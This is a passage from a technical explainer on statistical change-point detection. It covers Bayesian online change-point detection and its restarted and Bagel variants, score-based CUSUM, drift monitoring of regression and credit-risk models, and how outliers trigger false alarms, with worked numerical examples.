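The well readings measure nuclear magnetic response during drilling, and their average level jumps where the drill passes from one layer of rock into another. An expected gap of 250 amounts to about 16 changes in the full series. Adams and MacKay plotted a stretch of 1,100 readings, in which the run length drops at the visible jumps. Right after each jump the forecast becomes less certain, as it should when the new run has few data. (The series also contains outliers, which a detector of this kind can mistake for breaks.)

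In the stock-market data, Adams and MacKay looked for changes in the volatility of returns. Their prior is centred on daily moves of about 1 percent. On the plot of the results, they marked the conviction of two Watergate defendants in January 1973, the start of the OPEC oil embargo that October, and President Nixon's resignation in August 1974. These events are only weak confirmation of the detected changes, because in three years this eventful, a change in volatility at any time would probably fall near some major news event.

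The event marked in the coal-mining data is the Coal Mines Regulations Act of 1887. Changes in the rate of rare events are slow to detect. If the old rate were known to be three disasters a year and disasters then stopped, about three years would pass before a change became more likely than not, given the hazard and prior in the table. Part of the delay comes from the prior, under which a new regime averages about one disaster a week, so a week without one has a probability of only one half.

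Adams and MacKay present the results of these experiments only as plots of the data above plots of the run-length distribution. They don't count false alarms, measure delays or compare the algorithm with another detector, and they don't define a rule for raising an alarm. The plots show that one algorithm can handle changes in a mean, a variance and a rate if the user swaps the predictive model, but they don't show how often it would be wrong.

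### What one reading can do

Suppose a long run has established that the mean is 0, so its prediction for the next reading is N(0, 1). A new regime would predict N(0, 101), and the hazard is 1/250. When a reading x arrives, the odds that it still belongs to the old run are

(1 − H) / H × N(x; 0, 1) / N(x; 0, 101) ≈ 2,502 × e^(−0.495x²)

where N(x; m, v) is the normal density at x. The factor 2,502 is 249, the prior odds against a change, times √101, because the new regime spreads its probability over a range about ten times as wide.

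| Reading x | Odds for "no change" | P(r = 0) | P(r = 1) | P(old run continues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29 to 1 | 0.4% | 3.3% | 96.3% |
| 4 | 0.91 to 1 | 0.4% | 52.2% | 47.4% |
| 5 | 1 to 95 | 0.4% | 98.6% | 1.0% |

Between 3 and 5 standard deviations, the algorithm goes from near certainty that nothing has changed to near certainty that something has.

In Adams and MacKay's recursion, a constant hazard H makes the normalised probability P(r = 0) exactly H at every step, whatever the data. A change takes effect only with the next reading, so the existing runs account for the current reading whether or not a change occurs. The growth weights therefore add up to (1 − H) times the sum of w_r × π_r, and the change weight is H times the same sum. Dividing the change weight by the total leaves H, so a program that raises an alarm only when P(r = 0) rises will never raise one.

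The evidence of a change appears at r = 1, which represents a run that began just before the reading, so the prior alone determines the prediction for that reading. As more readings arrive, the run's probability moves to r = 2, r = 3 and so on. Other authors count the reading itself as the start of the new run and immediately score it with the prior predictive. Their run-length labels differ by one, but the odds are the same.

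### From a distribution to an alarm

An alarm rule turns the run-length distribution into a yes-or-no decision. One simple rule raises an alarm when a newer run becomes more probable than the old one, which takes a single reading of 3.98 in the example. The rule in *Gaussian Process Change Point Models* (Saatçi, Turner and Rasmussen, 2010) instead requires the probability of a change since the last alarm to exceed 95 percent, which takes a reading of 4.66. In a stable regime, about one reading in 14,000 is at least 3.98 in either direction, and about one in 320,000 is at least 4.66. False alarms would be more frequent than this because several moderately high readings in a row can also trigger them.

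Another option is to add up the probability of all short run lengths. *BLAST* (2025), which applies BOCPD to streams of images, treats probability concentrated at short run lengths as a sign of a recent change. The result depends on the cutoff for "short". If a slight shift takes 40 readings to become convincing, the new run is already 40 readings long by then, and a sum that includes only runs shorter than 20 readings can miss it. Including every possible change since the last alarm avoids this problem.

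If the hazard and the prior are correct, at most 5 percent of the alarms raised at 95 percent probability are false. But the engineers rarely know how often changes come, and the hazard they choose also acts as a threshold. For an alarm at probability c, the logarithm of the evidence for a change has to exceed

log( c / (1 − c) ) + log( (1 − H) / H )

With c = 0.95 and H = 1/250, this is 2.9 + 5.5 ≈ 8.5. Dividing the hazard by ten adds about 2.3, which is the same as raising a CUSUM threshold by that amount.

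The prior for the new regime affects the evidence. The table gives the single reading each setting requires when the old run still predicts N(0, 1).

| Expected gap | Prior standard deviation of the new mean | Reading for even odds | Reading for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 | 3.33 | 4.13 |
| 250 | 10 | 3.98 | 4.66 |
| 2,500 | 10 | 4.52 | 5.14 |
| 250 | 1 | 4.84 | 5.94 |
| 250 | 100 | 4.50 | 5.11 |

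A very wide prior makes a change harder to detect because it spreads the new regime's probability over values that never occur. A narrow prior also makes detection harder, because it makes a reading of 5 nearly as improbable in a new regime as in the old one.

Small shifts need several readings, and there a wide prior costs more. Take the eleven hours of forecast errors from the CUSUM example, with the old regime again known to be N(0, 1). If the prior variance of the new mean is v, the evidence for a change n readings ago, when those readings add up to S, is

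(1 + nv)^(−1/2) × e^( vS² / (2(1 + nv)) )

The six errors after the upgrade add up to 7.5. They are 21 times as probable under a change as without one with the narrower prior (v = 1), but only 4.4 times with the wider one (v = 100). Summing these ratios over all eleven possible starting hours gives 85 and 16. With a hazard of 1/250 and at most one change, the probability of a change by hour 11 is about 25 percent with the narrower prior and 6 percent with the wider one. CUSUM with a threshold of 4 raised its alarm in that hour. BOCPD that raises an alarm when the probability of a change reaches 95 percent is roughly as cautious as CUSUM with a threshold between 8 and 9.

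Saatçi and colleagues found BOCPD highly sensitive to settings such as the hazard and the prior, and they tuned both on training data by maximising the probability the algorithm assigned to each next reading. *Confirmatory Bayesian Online Change Point Detection in the Covariance Structure* (2019) likewise reports that unsuitable parameters distort the run-length distribution, and adds statistical tests as a check.

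BOCPD can reverse its conclusion that a change occurred, which a CUSUM alarm can't do. If a reading of 0 follows the reading of 5, the odds go from 95 to 1 for a change to 7 to 1 against it. This helps only if nobody has acted yet. Under the 95 percent rule, the reading of 5 has already triggered the alarm, and the restart has deleted the old run.

Saatçi and colleagues compared BOCPD with CUSUM on the movements of a honey bee switching between three stages of its dance. In a plot, their version of BOCPD matched the labelled switches quite well, whereas CUSUM raised many alarms after some switches and none after others. Their version also used a more flexible model of the movement within each stage, so the alarm rule may not explain the difference. On records of the Nile's lowest annual level, the only change it detected with full confidence came soon after a new gauge went into use in the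 year 715. However, the researchers had tuned the model on the years 622 to 821, which include that change.

### Restarted BOCPD

Alami, Maillard and Féraud (2020), in *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-point Detector achieves Optimal Detection Delay*, modified the algorithm so that they could prove limits on its false alarms and delay. They consider yes/no readings, such as whether a request to a server fails. Each possible starting time has its own forecaster, which predicts from the readings since then. If there are n such readings and k were failures, the forecaster gives a probability of (k + 1) / (n + 2) that the next reading will be a failure.

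In ordinary BOCPD, the initial weight of a new run sums over every possible history of earlier changes. The number of histories grows so fast that the usual proof techniques fail. Alami and colleagues replace this sum with the probability that the forecaster started at the last restart assigned to the data so far. They multiply it by a small number η, which replaces the hazard. After that, each forecaster's weight depends on how well it predicts.

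The algorithm restarts as soon as any later forecaster has more weight than the one begun at the last restart. In effect, the readings since the later forecaster began must be more than 1/η times as probable under it as under the older one. Alami and colleagues suggest an η of about 1/n, where n is the number of readings since the last restart.

Suppose 10 of the first 100 requests failed, and then several fail in a row. After two failures, the new forecaster has assigned them 26 times the probability that the old one did, short of the required 102. After three, the ratio is 159, and the algorithm restarts. If 100 of the first 1,000 requests had failed, a restart would take four failures in a row, because the required evidence grows with the length of the regime.

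The theorem on false alarms bounds the probability of any false alarm before the change by δ, provided η is small enough. The limit on η shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n but is much smaller than 1/n. For n = 1,000, δ = 5 percent and a possible break in the middle, η must be below one in a million. The practical choice of one in a thousand has no such guarantee, but it may still work well because bounds of this kind are usually conservative.

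The second theorem limits the delay, again with probability at least 1 − δ, provided η is not too small. If the failure rate changes by Δ after a long stable regime, the main term of the limit is

log(1/η) / (2Δ²)

For η = 1/1,000, that is about 345 readings if the rate changes by 10 percentage points and 38 if it changes by 30. In *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-Point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, Alami, Mahfoud and Moulines (2023) extend both theorems to readings with more than two categories. They also state a lower bound for any detector, which has the same form as the law for CUSUM, with log(1/δ) in place of log γ.

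Both papers call the restarted detector's delay order-optimal, which holds if the rates stay away from 0 and 1. The divergence in the lower bound is at least 2Δ² and can be much larger for rare events. When a failure rate rises from 1 to 11 percent, the divergence is 0.169 and 2Δ² is 0.02. If the logarithmic terms in the two bounds are equal, the guaranteed delay is more than eight times the lower bound.

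Cheng and Maghsudi (2023) measured the detector's errors in *Distributed Consensus Algorithm for Decision-Making in Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandit*. In their experiments, several agents repeatedly choose among options whose payoffs change abruptly, and each agent restarts its estimates after an alarm. They compared restarted BOCPD with a GLR detector. They also tested a third variant, in which an agent restarted only if at least half of its neighbours had also recently detected a change.

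| Data | Detector | Changes detected | Mean delay (steps) | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Restarted BOCPD | 108 of 120 | 106.7 | 0.024% |
| | With voting | 93 of 120 | 63.1 | 0.002% |
| | GLR | 60 of 120 | 99.3 | 0.0003% |
| Yahoo news clicks | Restarted BOCPD | 358 of 400 | 257.2 | 0.004% |
| | With voting | 314 of 400 | 234.8 | 0.001% |
| | GLR | 77 of 400 | 730.3 | 0.006% |
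| Digital marketing | Restarted BOCPD | 556 of 770 | 105.1 | 0.010% |
| | With voting | 481 of 770 | 79.0 | 0.003% |
| | GLR | 144 of 770 | 194.2 | 0.011% |

On the synthetic data, restarted BOCPD found far more changes than the GLR but raised about 80 times as many false alarms. The agents that used it made worse choices overall than those with the GLR, because each false alarm erased what they had learned. When both methods used the same voting, restarted BOCPD led to better choices. On the Yahoo data, its false-alarm rate was lower than the GLR's, yet without voting its agents again did worse. Four of the real changes in that data left the best option the same, so restarting after them only discarded information.

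*A Pragmatical Approach to Anomaly Detection Evaluation in Edge Cloud Systems* (2024) instead controls the false alarms of restarted BOCPD by adding a stopping rule that averages its detections over several runs.

### Gradual change

BOCPD assumes that one regime ends and another begins between two readings. Browne (2022), in *A Change-dynamic Model for the Online Detection of Gradual Change*, tested it on a transition that takes a hundred readings. The mean stayed at 1 for 25 readings, fell by 0.002 per reading until it reached 0.8, and then stayed there for another hundred, with noise of standard deviation 0.05.

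With a 95 percent rule, BOCPD took 53 readings on average to report the start of the decline. By then the mean had fallen by two standard deviations. In all 30 simulated series it reported a single change, near the middle of the slope, and never detected the end. The old run adapts to the first part of the decline, so it fits later readings better than it should. A run that starts during the decline fits later readings worse than it should, because its early readings keep its estimate above the final level. Other values for the hazard and the prior made little difference in this experiment, unlike in the work of Saatçi and colleagues.

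Browne's model treats the start and the end of a slope as separate events. It detected the start after 22 readings and the end after 30, with one false alarm across the 30 series. It had a considerable advantage because it was given the noise level, the initial mean and the slope to within 10 percent. A wider range for the slope gave similar results but longer delays. Another model was given the exact levels before and after the decline but assumed an abrupt jump. It took 60 readings and missed the end, so the assumption of an abrupt change seems to matter more than missing information.

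### Bagel

In November 2026, Yang, Fearnhead and Grose published *Bagel*, a Bayesian detector for linear models. Fearnhead also co-authored the 2007 algorithm. A linear model can include a trend and a daily cycle, and Bagel looks for a change in any part of it. It considers at most one change at a time, which simplifies the computation and lets the parameters after the change depend on those before it, whereas Adams and MacKay require them to be independent. Bagel can therefore detect a trend line that bends without a jump, such as the start of one of Browne's slopes.

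The method raises an alarm when the probability of a change exceeds a constant c. Yang and colleagues argue that the prior probability of a change should not grow with time while monitoring continues, because an early change would probably have caused an alarm by now. They keep this prior constant and set c by simulating data without a change. A different prior would then lead to a different c but the same alarms, so engineers no longer have to guess how often changes occur.

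Bagel also replaces pruning, a common shortcut that keeps only the most probable change dates, say 50, and permanently deletes the rest. In one simulation with a change at reading 1,500, pruning had by reading 1,600 deleted dates that would have been among the most probable at reading 2,000. Bagel instead merges neighbouring dates into one group that shares a single estimate of the new regime. It merges where this distorts the overall estimate least, either because the earlier group is improbable or because the two groups imply nearly the same new regime. Within each group it stores how the probability was divided among the dates, so no date is lost.

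Yang and colleagues compared both shortcuts with the exact calculation on 500 simulated series, each with an unknown noise level and a change in the mean at reading 1,000. They set the thresholds so that 5 percent of series without a change gave a false alarm within 2,000 readings.

| Method | Average delay | Premature or missing alarms | Overlap with the exact 95% set of dates |
|---|---|---|---|
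| Exact | 282 | 4% | 1.00 |
| Bagel, 50 groups | 282 | 4% | 0.90 |
| Pruning, 50 dates | 306 | 8% | 0.14 |
| Pruning, 200 dates | 287 | 5% | 0.42 |

Pruning makes little difference to engineers who only want an alarm, provided they keep 200 dates, and the most probable date is usually still right. Pruning mainly makes the range of plausible dates less reliable, which matters to anyone who has to find out which software update caused the break.

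Yang and colleagues also ran Bagel on a week of 2024 data from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Each reading was the average number of tokens (pieces of text) that language models generated per programming request over five minutes. They calibrated the detector on the first day, a Friday, and included a daily cycle in their model. Bagel found three changes. Two involved a shift in the level, and the alarms came 7 and 20 readings after the estimated dates of the changes. The other was mainly a change in the shape of the daily cycle, and Bagel took 278 readings, or 23 hours, to detect it.

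The data has no labels to check these alarms against. The estimated dates fall on Saturday, Sunday and Monday morning, and Bagel found no more breaks from Monday to Thursday. It probably detected the weekend, which a model with a daily cycle but no weekly one can only treat as a series of breaks.

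## Score-based detection in a regression model that learns from a stream

CUSUM and BOCPD both need the probability density of each reading. For some learned models, that density is impractical to compute. For others, such as a regression that forecasts server load, engineers mainly want to know whether the fitted coefficients still hold. Detectors for both situations use gradients, and researchers in each area call their own gradient "the score".

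The data score is the gradient of the log-density with respect to the observation. It measures how much more or less probable a slightly higher reading would be. The parameter score is the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the model's parameters. It measures how much a slightly higher parameter would raise or lower the probability of the observed reading. For a normal distribution with mean θ and standard deviation 1, the data score of a reading x is θ − x and the parameter score is x − θ, so they differ only in sign. In a regression they have little in common, because the data score has one entry for each measured quantity and the parameter score has one for each coefficient.

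### CUSUM without the normalising constant

Some models specify a density only up to a constant factor, through a positive function g(x). The density is g(x)/Z, where the normalising constant Z is the integral of g over all possible readings. Z can be infeasible to compute when each reading consists of many numbers. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (Wu, Diao and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which ordinary CUSUM was already too slow with four numbers per reading.

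The log-likelihood ratio contains log(Z0/Z1), so an error in that term enters the sum at every step. In the server example, an error of +1/2 would cancel the downward drift that keeps false alarms rare. The data score doesn't contain Z, because log Z is the same for every x and vanishes on differentiation. (Altamirano, Briol and Knoblauch (2023), in *Robust and Scalable Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, use the same property in a version of BOCPD that tolerates outliers.)

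In place of the log-likelihood, Wu and colleagues measure how well a density f fits a reading by the Hyvärinen score. For a reading that is a single number, it is

H(x, f) = ½ ( d/dx log f(x) )² + d²/dx² log f(x)

A lower Hyvärinen score means a better fit. To see why, let p be the true density and consider the Fisher divergence, which is half the average squared difference between the data scores of p and f. It is zero only if the two densities are equal. Expanding the square gives three terms: one that doesn't involve f, the average of ½ (d/dx log f)², and a cross term that contains the unknown data score of p. Integration by parts turns the cross term into the average of the second derivative of log f. The average Hyvärinen score therefore equals the Fisher divergence minus a constant, so it is lowest when f is the true density.

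The detector keeps Page's recursion and replaces the log-likelihood ratio with

z = λ ( H(x, f0) − H(x, f1) )

where λ is a positive multiplier. For a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation 1, the first derivative of the log-density is −(x − m) and the second is −1, so H is (x − m)²/2 − 1. If the mean changes from 0 to 1 and λ = 1, then

z = x²/2 − (x − 1)²/2 = x − 1/2

This is exactly the increment of ordinary CUSUM, so the table of eleven forecast errors would look the same.

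The multiplier is necessary because the Hyvärinen score, unlike the likelihood ratio, depends on the units of x. If both regimes have standard deviation σ, the difference in Hyvärinen scores is the log-likelihood ratio divided by σ², so setting λ = σ² recovers the log-likelihood ratio. In general, Wu and colleagues require e^z to average at most 1 in the old regime, a condition the likelihood ratio always satisfies. The mean time to false alarm is then at least e^h for a threshold h, as with CUSUM. They suggest estimating λ from past readings as the positive value at which e^z averages 1 in the sample. If λ is twice the largest allowed value, the guaranteed minimum drops from e^h to e^(h/2).

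After the change, the sum rises by λ times the Fisher divergence F(f1‖f0) per reading. For a large required mean time to false alarm γ, the delay is about

log γ / ( λ F(f1‖f0) )

Wu and colleagues define the Fisher divergence without the factor ½, but this formula needs it. No increment that satisfies the condition on e^z can be larger on average after the change than the log-likelihood ratio, so in this limit the method can at best equal CUSUM. The loss is often small. For example, if the standard deviation of a normal reading doubles from 1 to 2, the largest allowed λ is about 0.68, and the sum rises by an average of 0.77 per reading, compared with 0.81 for CUSUM.

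The loss can also be large enough to make a change practically undetectable. Suppose the load readings split evenly between two clusters ten standard deviations apart, and after the change 90 percent fall in the upper one. CUSUM then gains 0.37 per reading on average. But the density has nearly the same shape within each cluster as before, and the data score depends only on that shape, so the Hyvärinen increment is close to zero except for the rare reading that lands between the clusters.

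In simulations by Wu and colleagues, the method's delay was competitive with CUSUM's at the same mean time to false alarm. On non-normal data, it did better than two detectors that compare samples without modelling the density. *Asymptotically Optimal Change Detection for Unnormalized Pre- and Post-Change Distributions* (2024) instead estimates the normalising constants where feasible, which allows performance close to CUSUM's. *Score-Based Quickest Change Detection and Fault Identification for Multi-Stream Signals* (2025) extends the Hyvärinen method from one stream to several.

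All of these methods need a model of the readings both before and after the change. Engineers with a fitted forecaster usually have only its coefficients and the latest data, so the parameter score is more useful to them.

### Why the parameter score moves with the best fit

Fitting a model by maximum likelihood means choosing the coefficients that maximize the average log-likelihood of the training data. At that maximum, the gradient of the average log-likelihood is zero. This gradient is the average of the parameter scores, which are the gradients of each observation's log-likelihood, so the scores average zero over the training data. This holds even if the model is misspecified, because it follows from the fitting alone.

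If the relation between inputs and target then changes, the average log-likelihood of the new data usually peaks at different coefficients. At the old coefficients it slopes upward towards the new peak, so the average score is no longer zero.

A regression with one input shows what the score adds to the errors. Let x be the number of requests in an hour, measured from its average in units of its standard deviation, and let the forecast be a + bx. The noise is normal with standard deviation 1. Suppose the new software needs more processor time per request but no longer runs a background task, so that load at average traffic stays the same and only the slope rises, by δ. The forecast error e is then

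e = δx + noise

Since x averages zero, so does e. The forecasts are too low in busy hours and too high in quiet ones, and the errors cancel. The parameter score has two entries, e for the intercept a and xe for the slope b. The average of xe is δ times the average of x², which is δ. Here are four made-up hours with δ = 0.5:

| Requests x | Error e | Product xe |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.76 |
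| −1.2 | −0.2 | 0.24 |
| −1.4 | −1.2 | 1.68 |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.30 |

The errors add up to zero, but every product is positive. A CUSUM that adds e − 1/2 each hour still drifts down after this change. With a threshold of 5, its average wait for an alarm falls from 938 hours to about 370, but only because the errors have become more variable.

The engineers could watch the size of the errors instead, since their variance rises from 1 to 1.25. If x is normally distributed, the best CUSUM on the errors alone gains 0.013 per hour. The likelihood CUSUM for the change in slope uses the score for the slope. It adds δxe − δ²x²/2 each hour and gains 0.125 on average. By the logarithmic law, the CUSUM on the errors alone takes about nine times as long to detect the change.

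Changes in different coefficients can be hard to tell apart. If the engineers count requests from zero, so that x averages 2 with a standard deviation of 1, the same rise in slope moves the average score for the intercept to 1.0 and for the slope to 2.5, so both coefficients appear to have changed. The Fisher information matrix, here the average of the products of the inputs (including a constant 1 for the intercept), has rows (1, 2) and (2, 5). Multiplying the average scores by the inverse of this matrix recovers the actual changes, 0 for the intercept and 0.5 for the slope.

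### Monitoring a credit-risk model

Zhang, Bui and Apley (2020), in *Concept Drift Monitoring and Diagnostics of Supervised Learning Models via Score Vectors*, turn this into a general detector. They keep a running average of the score vector,

new average = w × latest score + (1 − w) × old average

with a small weight w, so that the average covers roughly the last 1/w observations. The detection statistic is the squared distance of this average from its usual value, scaled by the scores' covariance matrix so that naturally noisy coefficients don't dominate.

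To set the threshold, Zhang and colleagues divide a stable stretch of data in two. They fit the model and estimate the covariance on the first part, then compute the statistic on the second. The threshold is a high quantile of those values, such as the level that only one in a thousand exceeds. Neighbouring values of a running average are nearly equal, so exceedances come in clusters, and this threshold doesn't produce one false alarm every thousand observations. If the model has many coefficients, the covariance matrix may have no usable inverse, so they add a small constant to its diagonal or monitor only some of the coefficients.

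In one simulation, Zhang and colleagues changed the coefficients of a logistic regression, a model of yes/no outcomes, in a way that left the old model's error rate at 26 percent. A detector that monitored the error rate missed the change, but the score detector found it promptly. Refitting the model lowered the error rate to 15 percent, so missing the change would have led to avoidable errors. In further simulations, they compared the two kinds of detector at the same median time to false alarm. The score detector had the shorter median delay in every example, sometimes by a factor of four or five, and its advantage was typically larger for small changes.

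They also used data on 196,587 credit-card customers, of whom 1.8 percent defaulted within nine months of opening an account. They fitted a model on data from 2003 to 2005, set the thresholds on data from 2006, and monitored January 2007 to August 2008. The score detector consistently exceeded its threshold from about March 2007. A detector that monitored the classification error did so only from about January 2008, ten months later, when the stock market had already begun to fall. The results were similar for a logistic regression and a small neural network.

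The separated scores also indicated two plausible changes. The intercept rose, which means that customers with the same characteristics had become more likely to default, and an older risk score used as an input lost predictive value.

This is a single historical episode, with no record of when the relation changed and too few events to estimate a false-alarm rate. The intercept had also been drifting upward since about June 2006, the middle of the year used to set the thresholds. The supposedly stable data therefore already contained part of the change, which may have made the detector less sensitive.

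### Testing a finished batch

Liu, Salmon and Harchaoui (2021), in *Score-Based Change Detection for Gradient-Based Learning Machines*, use parameter scores retrospectively. They fit one model to a whole batch, so its scores sum to zero. For each possible change time, they sum only the scores after it. This partial sum stays near zero unless there is a change, in which case the earlier and later data pull the coefficients in opposite directions and the sum is large. The test needs only one fit for all the possible change times, and standard machine-learning software can compute the gradients and the scaling.

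If nothing has changed, the scaled and squared sum for a given change time roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the model has parameters. The "linear" test compares the largest value over all change times with a quantile of this distribution, raised to account for the number of change times tested. It can miss a change in a single parameter because it also adds the noise from all the others. The "scan" test therefore searches small subsets of the parameters for a change. Liu and colleagues combine the two tests and divide the allowed false-alarm probability between them.

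The simulated linear model had 101 parameters and 1,000 observations, with a change halfway through. With a 5 percent false-alarm probability split equally between the linear and scan tests, the linear test's threshold is about 169, compared with an average of 101 when nothing has changed. The scan test's threshold for a single parameter is about 29, compared with an average of 1. In the simulations, the combined test performed well whether one parameter changed or twenty. The theoretical thresholds were too high, giving false-alarm rates far below 5 percent, while thresholds set by resampling the data gave a rate of about 6.5 percent.

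Liu and colleagues then joined subtitles from pairs of television seasons and tested whether the language had changed from polite to rude or the reverse. *Friends* and *Modern Family* were the polite shows, and *The Sopranos* and *Deadwood* were the rude ones. Both tests detected all 32 changes in rudeness. But the linear test also raised an alarm in 27 of the 32 pairs without such a change, and the scan test in 11. Ten of the scan test's 11 alarms came from pairs that join two different shows. These differ in topic and vocabulary even if they are equally polite, so the ten alarms are false only if the goal is to detect changes in rudeness alone.

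### A quantile regression that restarts itself

*Adaptive Iterative Hard Thresholding for Online High-dimensional Quantile Regression* (Zhou and Lin, June 2026) combines a parameter-score detector with a model that learns from the stream and restarts after an alarm. The model forecasts a quantile of the target. For example, engineers could use it to predict the level that load will exceed in only 10 percent of hours, so that they have enough machines for the other 90 percent.

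For a quantile level q, the loss is q times the error when the load is above the forecast and 1 − q times the error's size when it is below. With q = 0.9, a forecast that is too low costs nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount. The parameter score, here the gradient of minus the loss, is

0.9x if the load is above the forecast, and −0.1x if it is not

where x is the vector of inputs. The entry for the intercept has x = 1. If the load exceeds the forecast in 10 percent of hours, as it should, that entry averages 0.1 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0. If the upgrade raises the share to 40 percent, the average becomes 0.4 × 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30.

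This score does not depend on the size of the error. The entry for the intercept is 0.9 whether the load exceeds the forecast by 1 or by 1,000. In a squared-error regression, the corresponding entry is the error itself, so one faulty reading with an error of 60 moves the average over 100 hours by 0.6, twice as much as the upgrade does here. In the quantile regression, one faulty reading can move the average by at most 0.01, so Zhou and Lin need no assumption about how extreme the noise can be. This bound covers only errors in the target. The score still grows in proportion to x, so a corrupted request count can distort it, and they assume in their theory that extreme inputs are rare.

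The model may have thousands of inputs, of which only a few matter. After each observation it adjusts some of its coefficients by a small step along the average score of recent data. Occasionally it keeps only the largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero, which is called hard thresholding. If it did this after every step, a relevant coefficient that started at zero would have to overtake an established one in a single step, which becomes impossible as the steps shrink. Zhou and Lin therefore threshold rarely at first, so that relevant coefficients have time to grow, and more often once the fit has stabilised.

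The shrinking steps make the model accurate in a stable regime but slow to adapt when the regime changes. A restart brings back the large steps. With the main simulation's settings, a late-phase step after 2,000 observations is about 1/2,000 the size of the first step of a new run.

### Two windows and a frozen reference

The detector compares the last n observations with the n observations before them. It takes the coefficients as they stood just before both windows began and freezes them as a reference. Using this reference, it computes the average score in each window and takes the difference for every coefficient. The statistic is the largest absolute difference. If it exceeds the threshold

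b = 2C √( log(pT/δ) / n )

the model makes a hard restart. It sets all coefficients to zero, deletes its stored data and goes back to large steps and rare thresholding. In the formula, p is the number of coefficients, T the length of the stream, δ the allowed probability of failure, and C a constant that has to be large enough for the theory to hold.

The reference has to predate both windows because a fit adapts to the data that produced it. Coefficients that had already learned from the later window would have moved towards the new regime, shrinking the scores that reveal the change. Coefficients fitted to the earlier window can cause a false alarm instead. With more coefficients than observations, a fit can reproduce that window exactly, including its noise, so its errors would be larger in the later window even if nothing had changed. If the reference is older than both windows, the scores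 in each come from data the fit has not used, and their average approaches its true value as n grows.

From this, Zhou and Lin prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, noise moves every window's average by no more than b/4. Two windows from the same regime then differ by at most b/2, too little to trigger a restart. The probability of any false restart is therefore at most δ. Because this bound covers the whole stream, the threshold has to grow with the stream's length, but only as the square root of its logarithm.

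Suppose the average score jumps by J at the change. After n more observations, the later window contains only new data and the earlier one only old data, so the expected difference is J, apart from a small correction for errors in the reference. A jump of 2b plus that correction is therefore large enough to cause a restart within n observations. Since b is proportional to 1/√n, halving the smallest jump that the theory covers requires a window four times as long.

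A large jump can be detected before the later window fills with new data. If only a fraction of that window comes from after the jump, the expected difference is that fraction of J. Ignoring noise, the alarm therefore comes about nb/J observations after the jump. The table compares two window lengths, with thresholds in the ratio the formula requires.

| Jump in the average score | Delay with n = 100, b = 0.15 | Delay with n = 400, b = 0.075 |
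|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1 | Missed | 300 |

The longer window detects the small change but takes twice as long to detect the large one. A small change doesn't become easier to detect with time the way it does with a well-designed CUSUM. Once 2n observations have passed since the change, both windows lie in the new regime and the difference returns to zero, so a change not detected by then is missed.

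The detector also can't run for the first 2n observations after a restart, because both windows must contain only data from after it. The theory assumes that each regime lasts long enough for the model to recover and for three further windows to pass. Then each change adds at most the loss from n observations of delay and from relearning the coefficients. A false restart would add a second round of relearning, but the theorem applies only when no false restarts occur.

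### The simulations

Zhou and Lin first tested the learner on data without any change. It estimated the median from 2,000 inputs, of which 20 mattered. Over 10,000 observations, their method learned faster and ended with much smaller errors than two standard online learners, one that keeps all the coefficients and another that shrinks them gradually. The advantage held at every noise level they tried and when up to 20 percent of the noise came from a much more extreme distribution. In a second experiment with 400 inputs, thresholding on their schedule gave smaller final errors than thresholding after every step or at fixed intervals.

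The restart experiment used 200 inputs and 4,000 observations. Ten inputs determined the target for the first 2,000 observations, and ten different inputs determined it for the rest. Across five runs, the average detection delay was about 265 observations. By the end, the model had identified exactly the ten new inputs, with a mean squared error of about 0.03. Versions without a restart ended with much larger errors because their coefficients still reflected data from before the change. A version that restarted but thresholded after every step recovered only partially, so recovery depended on the learning method as well as on prompt detection.

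For this experiment, Zhou and Lin modified the theorem's detector to prevent repeated restarts after brief fluctuations. They required the signal to persist and added a waiting period after each alarm. The persistence requirement lengthens the delay, so the theorem's guarantee of n observations doesn't apply to the figure of 265.

The design also favours a hard restart, because ten new inputs replace all ten old ones and nothing the model has learned is worth keeping. After a software upgrade that changes only the processor time per request, the effects of the hour and the weekday would still hold, but a hard restart would delete the model's estimates of them too. Zhou and Lin start from zero mainly because it simplifies the proof, and they note that keeping the old coefficients as a starting point may be useful in practice.

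## Outliers mistaken for breaks in drilling and stock-market data

A hard restart is most wasteful when the regime hasn't changed, and a single faulty reading can trigger one. A CUSUM designed to detect a shift of one standard deviation doesn't limit how much one reading can add to the sum. A reading 10 standard deviations above the mean adds 9.5, enough to cross a threshold of 5 on its own.

If the readings were normally distributed, one large enough to trigger an alarm by itself (5.5 or more) would occur about once in 6,000 years of hourly data. The formula that gives a mean time to false alarm of 938 hours therefore makes practically no allowance for such readings. If a fault in the monitoring software turns one reading in 100 into a 10, the first 10 arrives after 100 hours on average and always triggers an alarm, so the mean time to false alarm can't exceed 100 hours. With a threshold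 of 8, the formula gives 2.2 years, but the true mean still can't exceed 100 hours.

Raising the threshold to 10 doubles the delay for a real shift to 20 hours, and roughly half of the outliers still trigger an alarm, because the readings around them have to add only another half unit. Capping what any one reading can add, for example at 2, works better. The mean time to false alarm is then several hundred hours despite the outliers. After a real shift of one standard deviation, few readings reach the cap, so the sum rises by 0.47 per hour instead of 0.5. The cap delays detection more when the shift is large. If the errors jump by 10 standard deviations, ordinary CUSUM raises an alarm within one hour, while the capped version takes three.

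### The drilling data with the outliers left in

BOCPD has the same weakness. In the earlier example, a reading of 5 made a change 95 times as probable as no change. For a reading of 10, the odds of a change exceed 10¹⁸ to 1. Later readings don't always correct the mistake. If they return to the old level, the most probable history may contain two changes, with the outlier as a one-reading regime between them. In the same example, this remains the most probable history for an outlier beyond about six standard deviations, even after 100 ordinary readings.

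The well readings that Adams and MacKay used contain outliers of this kind, which researchers usually remove before they test a detector. Altamirano and colleagues attribute them to short events in geological history, such as floods, earthquakes and volcanic activity. The outliers may interest a geologist, but they don't mark a new layer of rock.

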